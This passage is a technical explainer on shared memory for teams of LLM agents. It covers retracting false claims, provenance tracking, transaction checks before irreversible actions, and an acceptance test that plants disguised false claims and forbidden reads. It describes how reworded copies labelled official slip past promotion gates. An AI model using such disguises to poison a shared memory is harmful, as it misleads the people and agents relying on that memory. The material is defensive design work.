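1. **Freeze the entry.** When the database agent disputes the claim at 14:25, the store stops new claims and actions from relying on it. It keeps the text and the links.
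2. **Find its readers and descendants.** The read log lists the agents that received the text. The links lead from entry 1 to entries 2, 3 and 5, and from entry 2 to the restart. A search that went only one step would miss the restart.
3. **Re-check each descendant,** starting with those closest to entry 1. The question is whether the descendant still has a complete reason without the withdrawn claim.
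4. **Keep, re-derive or withdraw it.** Entry 3 stays because of the network test. The summary program rebuilds entry 2 from the remaining entries. The metrics agent replaces entry 5 with "The error rate fell to zero after the restart", which its readings support on their own. The record of the restart also stays, because the restart happened, but the software marks its reason as withdrawn.
5. **Notify agents whose prompts still contain the claim or a descendant.** A change in the store doesn't reach text that the software has already pasted into a prompt.

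A notice withdrawing a false claim should also give the evidence against it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains that theories of belief change distinguish dropping a belief from adopting its opposite. Withdrawing "the database is overloaded" leaves open whether it was overloaded, and only the database agent's measurement shows that the load was normal.

An engineer should also check that the correction has worked. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), errors faded from the ordinary replies of two small models but stayed in memory, and targeted questions could still bring them out. The check should therefore include searching the store for the claim in several wordings and asking each notified agent about the database directly.

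### Doyle's justifications

This procedure comes from Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977). Doyle's program records the reasons for each belief, so it can update its beliefs step by step when it retracts a hypothesis. The method is now called justification-based truth maintenance. De Kleer's later system, described above, lists the basic assumptions under each conclusion, whereas Doyle's records only the immediate reasons and traces them back when needed.

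A belief can have several justifications, and each justification lists beliefs that must all hold. The program labels a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications is complete, and "out" otherwise:

in(c) = true if c has a justification J such that in(x) = true for every x in J

Entry 5 has one justification with three parts, so it goes out as soon as entry 1 does. Entry 3 has two separate justifications, and the network test alone is enough to keep it in. A justification can also require that some other belief be out. For example, a load reading might count as current unless someone has restarted the server since.

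Suppose the summary program writes a new summary that cites entry 5, and the metrics agent then cites that summary as further support for entry 5. After the curator withdraws entry 1, the summary and entry 5 would still seem justified because each cites the other. Doyle's system rules out such circular support by requiring support to be well founded, which means that every chain of reasons must end outside the loop. One way to ensure this is to mark all of entry 1's descendants out first, then bring back only those that the program can justify from beliefs that are still in. This restores entry 3 but leaves entry 5 and the new summary out.

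### Reasons in ordinary language

Doyle's program could record a reason each time it drew an inference. With language models, a person or program has to work out from text which entries a claim depends on. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a model that extracts justifications from dialogue but receives only part of the store at a time.

*PACMI* (2026) identifies two further differences from classical truth maintenance. An agent has to rank memories, so a memory's validity is a matter of degree rather than in or out. The system also keeps old records, because they are still the right answer to questions about the past. For example, if an engineer later asks why the repair agent restarted the server, the correct answer is entry 1.

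Following the links between claims is easy when the links are correct. In tests reported in *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a program that had the correct links found every affected claim, including the indirect ones. Each search took less than a microsecond in conversations of up to 2,000 turns. The errors come from wrong links, which can cause both missed and unnecessary revisions, according to *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026).

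*TRACE* (2026) reduces unnecessary revisions by using a scanner to propose many pairs of statements that might conflict, then a verifier to check each pair against the original observations. Two statements don't conflict just because they share a topic. A later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate a travel plan, but a new destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old one.

Rebuilding a descendant is harder than rebuilding ordinary software. *MemShift* (2026) points out that programs for rebuilding software after a change benefit when the same inputs always produce the same output. A language model that rewrites entry 2 may word it differently each time or introduce a new mistake, so the new summary needs its own check.

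### MemTX: commit first, then act

In MemTX, the transaction system that Li and colleagues propose, an agent first saves a claim as a draft and declares which entries it came from. The draft becomes a committed belief only if it passes four checks:

1. The writer's stated confidence is at least 0.6, or the source's authority is at least 0.9.
2. The claim is within its period of validity.
3. It doesn't lose to a conflicting entry that is newer or has more authority.
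4. None of its ancestors is awaiting withdrawal.

Irreversible tool calls must wait until relevant drafts are resolved. If someone later revokes a committed belief, the software finds everything derived from it. It revokes claims, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, records that someone must undo reversible actions, and logs irreversible ones as "leaked". In the outage, the restart would be logged as leaked.

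MemTX's rule is cruder than Doyle's because it revokes every claim derived from the withdrawn one. It would remove entry 3 even though the network test supports it, and the network agent would have to submit the entry again.

Li and colleagues checked the repair rule in about 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system, with at most four records and three simultaneous transactions. They found no violations in the final version. Through earlier checking, they had found a fault that left some descendants active when a transaction was cancelled.

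Li and colleagues then tested MemTX on 90 short scenarios, of which 60 contained a trap, such as a false tool result, and 30 required the agent to finish legitimate work. Another 56 harder scenarios each combined several faults. A separate test counted how many of 24 refund cases ended in an irreversible action based on a wrong value. The closest rival overall was Cordon, another transaction system, to which they had added a way to revoke descendants.

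| Model | 90 scenarios, MemTX / Cordon | 56 harder ones, MemTX / Cordon | Harmful refund cases, MemTX / Cordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% / 82.2% | 87.5% / 67.9% | 0 / 6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% / 67.8% | 51.8% / 39.3% | 0 / 4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% / 83.3% | 89.3% / 73.2% | 0 / 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% / 81.1% | 91.1% / 67.9% | 0 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% / 77.8% | 92.9% / 76.8% | 0 / 6 |

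With the strongest model, the two systems were statistically tied on the main set, but only MemTX avoided all harm in the refund cases. With the revocation of descendants switched off, MemTX's score on the main set fell by about 11 percentage points. The results favour MemTX partly because Li and colleagues built the scenarios around the faults it is meant to stop and wrote most of the rival versions themselves.

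Two kinds of harder scenario exposed gaps. In the first, an agent copied private text into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every system failed all of these cases with every model. Declared links proved fragile when GPT-5.5 copied the text without naming its source, so the check had no link to follow. In the second, the store correctly rejected an outdated claim, but the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction, where it no longer counted as late. The log agent could resubmit its overload claim the same way at 14:30, so the outage team's store should compare new proposals with withdrawn ones.

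### MAP-Graph: what an agent may use for which action

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, published in August, use provenance before an action as well as after a mistake. Their system records agents, sources, memories, claims and actions in one graph. When an agent searches, the software removes entries that it isn't allowed to read and ranks the rest by

score = similarity to the query × path trust

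Path trust is a product of several factors, such as the reliability of the sources and the number of times agents have reworded the information. An untrusted ancestor multiplies it by 0.25. The software rechecks the supporting entries before an action. Trust must be at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for a low- or medium-risk action and 0.85 for a high-risk one.

Suppose the summary in entry 2 has a source trust of 0.80, a factor of 0.87 for rewording and a factor of 0.95 for its writer. Its path trust is 0.80 × 0.87 × 0.95 = 0.66, which is enough for an answer but not for a restart. If the curator then marks entry 1 as untrusted, the summary's trust falls to 0.17 and it can no longer support an answer. The network agent's claim would also lose trust if its record listed both entry 1 and the network test, because the formula lowers trust for an untrusted ancestor even when another source is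 sufficient.

Wang and colleagues tested the design on 2,700 synthetic tasks from business, programming and research. In each task, four agents took one turn each, and the last one proposed an action. The system then had to allow the action, block it, edit it or send it for another check. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model. In the table, a task counts as a success if the system allowed a permissible action or stopped an impermissible one in any way.

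| Version | Successful tasks | Unsafe actions | Unauthorized read attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on each entry, no ancestry | 74.7% | 20.8% | 43.1% |
| Full MAP-Graph | 95.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Without path trust | 87.4% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Without the check before actions | 69.4% | 27.0% | 0% |
| Without the permission filter | 96.0% | 0.04% | 100% |

The version in the first row did worse because it ignored ancestry. It had much the same labels but could not follow them through several generations of entries. In the last row, agents without the permission filter had more information and completed slightly more tasks, but every observed attempt at an unauthorized read succeeded. A team that looked only at task results would have judged this version the best.

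In the 450 tasks where someone withdrew permission to use a source, MAP-Graph allowed no action that depended on it. The version without ancestry allowed such actions in 39% of them. But these withdrawals were explicit events in the tasks, and MAP-Graph doesn't detect contradictions, so the outage team would still need the curator to discover that entry 1 is false. MAP-Graph chose the exact expected response in only 72.7% of tasks and wrongly allowed 41 actions, all in the tasks that tested judgements of risk. Each version ran only once. With one of two other models, the version without ancestry completed slightly more tasks than MAP-Graph, though MAP-Graph still allowed fewer unsafe actions.

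### Who supplies the links

MemTX depends on agents to declare their sources, so it misses copying that they don't declare. MAP-Graph links each new entry to everything the agent retrieved and every source it could see at that step. This catches undeclared copying if the agent got the text through the store, but it also adds links to entries that the agent read and ignored.

MemClaw's provenance test shows that a store can trace an entry back to its origin when the links are correct. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes 50 chains of four entries each: an observation, a hypothesis, a repair and a check of that repair. The test program followed the links back from the last entry and rebuilt all 50 chains with the correct writer at every step, taking a median of 291 milliseconds per step. Earlier runs had lost parts of chains because the service rejected writes above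 ten a second, so the researchers slowed the test to eight writes a second.

The test program wrote the parent links itself, so the result shows that MemClaw preserves links, but not that agents supply them. The Qwen agents in the promotion benchmark declared none. The test also followed links only towards the source. To withdraw entry 1, a team has to find everything derived from it, which requires an index of each entry's children or a search of the whole store.

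A practical compromise is to save both kinds of link under different names. Declared links record the reasons the agent gave, and automatic links record everything that could have influenced it. The curator can re-check the declared descendants first, then look for signs of entry 1 in the entries linked only automatically.

### Influence without a false claim

Some influence can't be traced to any one claim. In *Memory Contagion* (June 2026), Liu tested whether a preference could spread through stored examples. An agent wrote four answers to each question, and a scoring program that favoured long answers chose one to store. A second agent, without that scoring program, then answered new questions with either these examples or neutral ones in its memory. Liu measured the distance between the two sets of results, where 0 means the biased examples made no difference.

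| Preference and model | Distance | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers, DeepSeek V4-Chat | 13.18 (95% interval 9.05 to 21.10) | 3 |
| Long answers, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.00 | 3 |
| Long answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Appeals to authority, such as "studies show" | 0.00 | 15 |

The preference for length therefore passed to later agents with one older model, but not with the two newer ones. When a language model condensed the stored examples before use, the distance for V4-Chat fell to 2.03, probably because summaries shorten long answers. The preference for appeals to authority didn't spread in any of the 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract still reports 11.45 for this preference, a figure from a single early run that Liu could not repeat.

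*Always-On Agents* states the result more strongly, reporting that evaluator bias spreads to later agents with "no safe contamination threshold", and doesn't mention the models that resisted. Liu observed an effect in the susceptible model when 20% of its memories were biased, the lowest nonzero share tested. Smaller shares might be harmless even for that model.

Withdrawing claims one by one wouldn't help the affected model, because the stored answers could all be true. In another part of the experiment, rewriting the examples to remove the preference reduced the distance from 6.82 to 0.70. The outage team could compare how a repair agent behaves with and without the examples saved from past outages. If the agent restarts servers more often with the examples, the set needs attention even if every entry is accurate.

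### What full provenance costs

**Storage** grows more with the number of links than with the number of entries. MAP-Graph's records averaged about 40 items and 247 links for a single task with four agents. A reduced version exported only 25 items and 71 links, and its success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower. Token use is a smaller concern. MAP-Graph used slightly fewer tokens than an ordinary shared memory, and MemTX used at most 14% more than the systems it was compared with.

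**Effort** depends on how many descendants someone has to re-check. The curator checks two entries a minute, so the four descendants of entry 1 take two minutes. If automatic links raised the number to 40, the last would wait 20 minutes. As with new proposals, the curator should start with the entries that a pending action depends on.

**Privacy** conflicts with keeping every record. A withdrawn note may contain a customer's details, and a read log shows which agents saw them. *Always-On Agents* points out that personal data can't be erased on request from a log that nobody can alter. The team could use the entry's links to find and clean any copies, then erase the entry's text but keep its identifier, times and links. The links can be sensitive too, and *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* recommends letting users correct or delete them.

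Correcting every record does not undo **irreversible actions**, such as the restart that closed the open connections. The team can only mark later measurements as affected and look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the release record. Recovery can also repeat the damage. If an engineer returns the repair agent to its saved state from 14:18, the agent may word its restart command a little differently, and the tool may treat this as a new request. To prevent this, the software should save the result of each irreversible call and return that result when the agent resumes. The restart tool could also save a list of open connections before each restart, so that the database agent could still find out which program had opened them.

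## A worked design for a team of six agents

A false claim is easier to withdraw when few agents have read it, and the number who read it depends on how partitions, write rules and promotion checks work together. The design below combines the three for the outage team as an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### Spaces, readers and writers

The design keeps the earlier split into a symptoms group (the metrics, log and network agents) and a changes group (the database, release and repair agents). The curator is a separate agent. The engineer on duty can read everything and take over the curator's queue.

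| Space or tool | Who can read it | Who can write to it or use it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes, one set per agent | The author | The author | None |
| Symptoms hypotheses | Symptoms group, curator | Symptoms group | The software records author, time and source |
| Changes hypotheses | Changes group, curator | Changes group | The same |
| Validated claims | All six agents, curator | Curator | Source-type gate, with labels that the software assigns |
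| Record of restarts and rollbacks | All six agents, curator | The tools themselves | None |
| Restart tool | Not applicable | Repair agent | Every claim behind the request is validated, current and undisputed |

The curator holds back the log agent's 14:10 guess because no load reading supports it, but promotes the measured finding that hundreds of requests could not get a free connection. If the repair agent tries to restart the server at 14:20, the tool blocks the attempt.

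Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, has the same rule for people, that only the operations team should modify the system during an incident. In its invented example, an engineer, Mary, is investigating failed datacenters when her colleague Malcolm deploys a change without telling her. The remaining servers restart with his change and then fail.

The team could implement much of the table with existing software. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the file system rejects writes to a store that an agent has mounted as read-only. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and session each memory came from. The team would still have to write the promotion check and the rule for the restart tool.

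### How far a claim travels

Suppose every agent reads every entry that it may read. In one open store, a claim reaches the five other agents. In the divided design, it reaches the author's group and, if the curator promotes it, the other group as well. With n agents in groups of g, and a probability p of promotion, the average number of readers is

reach = (g − 1) + p(n − g)

The source-type gate's promotion rates from the Correlated Promotion Benchmark can serve as estimates of p. The table uses the rates for Claude Opus 5, except in the last row, which uses those for Llama-3.1-8B.

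| Arrangement | Readers of a false claim | Readers of a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| One open store | 5 | 5 |
| Divided, Claude Opus 5 rates | 2 + 0.120 × 3 = 2.36 | 2 + 0.348 × 3 = 3.04 |
| Divided, Llama-3.1-8B rates | 2 + 0.137 × 3 = 2.41 | 2 + 0.133 × 3 = 2.40 |

The partition provides most of the limit on influence, but it restricts true and false claims equally, and only the gate can favour true ones. With the Claude rates, promotion adds about three readers of a true claim for each reader it adds of a false one. With the Llama rates that advantage disappears, so the team would lose half the readers of its true claims, and the only benefit would be that false claims spread less.

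*From Spark to Fire* gives the same numbers a second use. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a single falsehood spreads through a team, and finds that it grows at first if

βρ(A) > δ

Here β is the strength of transmission along a link, δ is the strength of correction, and ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links between agents. When every agent has the same number of links, ρ(A) equals that number. If a link that carries 12% of false claims counts as 0.12 of a link, ρ(A) is 5 for the open store and 2.36 for the divided one. To stop a falsehood from growing, correction would therefore have to be five times as strong as transmission in the open store, but only 2.36 times as strong in the divided one.

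### What the averages hide

The figure of 2.36 agents is an average, since a claim reaches two agents if the curator holds it back and five if the curator promotes it. In Li and colleagues' results by scenario type, the gate promoted six of 50 false claims with Claude agents, and all six were reworded copies labelled as official documents. Ten runs contained such a copy, and the gate promoted it in six. Such a copy therefore reaches roughly 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 agents on average, while the other false claims in those tests reach two.

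The true claims are just as uneven, because the gate promoted none that required an agent to combine two documents. The correct diagnosis of the outage is that kind of claim, since it combines the missing connections, the normal load and the 13:50 release. It could easily stay within one group until the engineer steps in.

The calculation also treats all readers alike, although only the repair agent can restart a server. A false claim from the symptoms group reaches that agent 12% of the time, but one from the database or release agent always does. Showing the repair agent only validated claims would close this route, but would also hide about two thirds of its own group's true findings if the benchmark's rates applied.

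### Where the controls interfere

Partitions can hide the second source that a promotion rule needs. Suppose the network agent sees the database refusing new connections, and the database agent sees that every connection is in use. These observations support each other, but they are in different groups, so neither agent can cite the other's. The curator can read both but may not notice the match.

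A discussion between the groups may not solve this. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which groups of people talked more about information everyone had than about information only one member had, and were less likely to find the right answer when the evidence was split. Language-model agents can do better. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents pooled their separate evidence and recovered the facts. But adding observers with no evidence of their own only moved groups from a wrong answer towards uncertainty, not towards the right answer. The curator should therefore ask the agents that can measure something, instead of asking all six to vote. The question should name the measurement ("How many connections are open?") and leave out the guess, or the guess will cross the partition.

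Duplicate removal can erase that corroboration even when both observations arrive. If the store merges "no connection available" with "all connections in use" and keeps one author, a rule that counts sources will count only one. When Li and colleagues used mem0 as the store behind the source-type gate, the share of correct answers with Claude fell from 60% to 52%. The other three models' scores hardly changed, so the drop may be due to chance. Duplicate removal can also reject a contradiction, as it may have done in MemClaw, so the outage store still checks for contradictions first. When it merges two entries, it should keep both authors and both sources.

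Old claims in append-only storage can still turn up in searches. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with facts that change, such as which team an athlete plays for. When the store kept every version of a fact, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions.

Ranking the newest version first is not enough. Murshed compared two stores whose searches returned the same current statement at the top for all 468 questions. One store kept the old versions, which filled the lower search results, and the other had overwritten them. Qwen2.5 14B answered 32.7% of questions correctly using the store with old versions and 98.3% using the overwritten store. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 68.4% and 97.9%. When the prompt also showed the year of each statement, the gap disappeared for Qwen and shrank to 1.5 percentage points for GLM.

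The outage team needs its old entries for tracing, so it can't overwrite them. It can show the time of every entry and have ordinary searches skip superseded ones, but someone has to check that the searches do skip them. Graphiti, a memory system that Murshed also tested, correctly marked most outdated entries as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks. Graphiti ranked the current fact first for 34.7% of questions with the default search and for 83.3% when the search used the marks.

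Supersession can also hide something true. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a memory in which a passing cold replaced a permanent allergy because both were filed under "health state". In the outage, a single field for "database state" would let "load normal" replace "connections exhausted". Both are true and the diagnosis depends on both, so load and open connections should be separate fields.

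Permissions and locks can be too coarse for the memory partitions they are used with. According to *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, an agent in MemClaw needs trust level 3 to reassign an entry to another agent, even within its own fleet. Level 3 also lets it write in other fleets, so a builder who grants it to an agent for handovers within one group also lets that agent write to the other group.

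MemTX's lock on irreversible actions has the opposite fault in a team like this, because it can block a call over another agent's unfinished draft, whatever the draft is about. With two busy hypothesis tiers, the restart tool might almost never be free. MemTX's stricter setting also requires the store to contain at least one fully checked belief, but Li and colleagues point out that the action need not rely on that belief. The outage tool avoids both problems by checking the claims behind each request, as long as the repair agent lists all of them.

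### An acceptance test

The builder can test the design on a copy of a past outage, with a simulated restart tool and planted entries. The order of the tests matters because a leak found in the first would make the results of the others unreliable.

**1. A forbidden read.** The engineer repeats the inventory's random-string test between the two groups, using each agent's own key and trying every route into the store. If n attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true leak rate is about 3.84/(n + 3.84), which falls below 1% after about 380 attempts. A script can make these requests without running a model, so they take little compute. The script should also try permitted reads. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for shared memory, measures usefulness, access limits and deletion together, and found that designs with competitive scores on ordinary recall tests were still brittle.

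**2. A planted false claim.** The engineer plants "The database is overloaded" among the symptoms hypotheses in three forms: as a bare statement, reworded as a second report, and reworded with an official label. The claim should sound like the log agent's usual reports. In *From Spark to Fire*, plain falsehoods had almost no effect in most settings, but falsehoods that fitted the sender's role and hid their purpose did far more damage. The engineer would therefore learn little from a pass on the bare statement alone.

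**3. A planted correction.** The engineer puts the database agent's normal load reading into the changes hypotheses while the overload claim is in the validated store, then measures how long the reading takes to reach the other group and whether the restart tool locks. The repair agent should have a limited number of lookups, as it would in a real outage. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent saw a correction only if it used one of its limited checks on the outdated memory, because the memory's text looked the same whether or not a newer record existed. If the repair agent misses the correction for this reason, the store should attach a notice to the old claim.

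**4. Two simultaneous writes.** Two agents edit the shared timeline at once, and two others submit contradictory load readings. The system should keep both edits and both readings. For the timeline, Anthropic's memory service has a built-in version check that compares hashes of the text.

This test also needs an agent that reads without writing, because Khan found that checks made at the moment of writing missed such agents. In one case, a triage agent read the first version of a ticket and handed the work on, and the ticket then changed. The triage agent had written nothing, so the store had nothing to check. The repair agent also writes nothing to the store when it reads a claim and calls the restart tool, so the tool has to check the claim's version itself.

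**5. A withdrawal.** The curator withdraws the planted claim, and the engineer shuts down the log agent. The engineer then checks the remaining agents as well as the store, because in *When Truth Is Distributed* honest agents sometimes kept relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left. The promotion rates used above don't measure correction. The benchmark's store let rules contest, demote or supersede entries in every round, but none did, and all 1,695 false entries they admitted stayed uncorrected.

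**6. Runs with sharing switched off.** Each agent gets a private store, as in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues. The engineer compares these runs with the divided design and with one open store, recording correct diagnoses, mistaken restarts and time to repair. This tests whether the team does better with the controls, after the other five tests have checked whether the controls work.

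| Test | Tighten a control if | Loosen a control if |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden read | Any agent gets the other group's string: fix the filter on that route | Agents can't find entries they may read: widen the search or correct the scopes |
| False claim | The curator promotes it: restrict which sources count as official | The curator also holds back a plain measurement: promote direct readings at once |
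| Correction | The old claim can still justify a restart: lock the tool on any dispute | The correction stays in one group: exchange findings sooner |
| Simultaneous writes | An edit or a reading disappears: add version checks, or relax duplicate removal | The store refuses most edits: split the timeline into separate entries |
| Withdrawal | A copy still supports an answer: record more links | A claim with its own evidence disappears too: re-check descendants instead of revoking them all |
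| Sharing off | Private agents do as well as the divided team: share less | The open store gives more correct diagnoses and no more mistaken restarts: merge the groups |

A single run of the last three tests is weak evidence, because the agents' timing and wording vary between runs. After any change, the engineer should start again from the first test, since loosening a scope to let a correction through can also allow a forbidden read.
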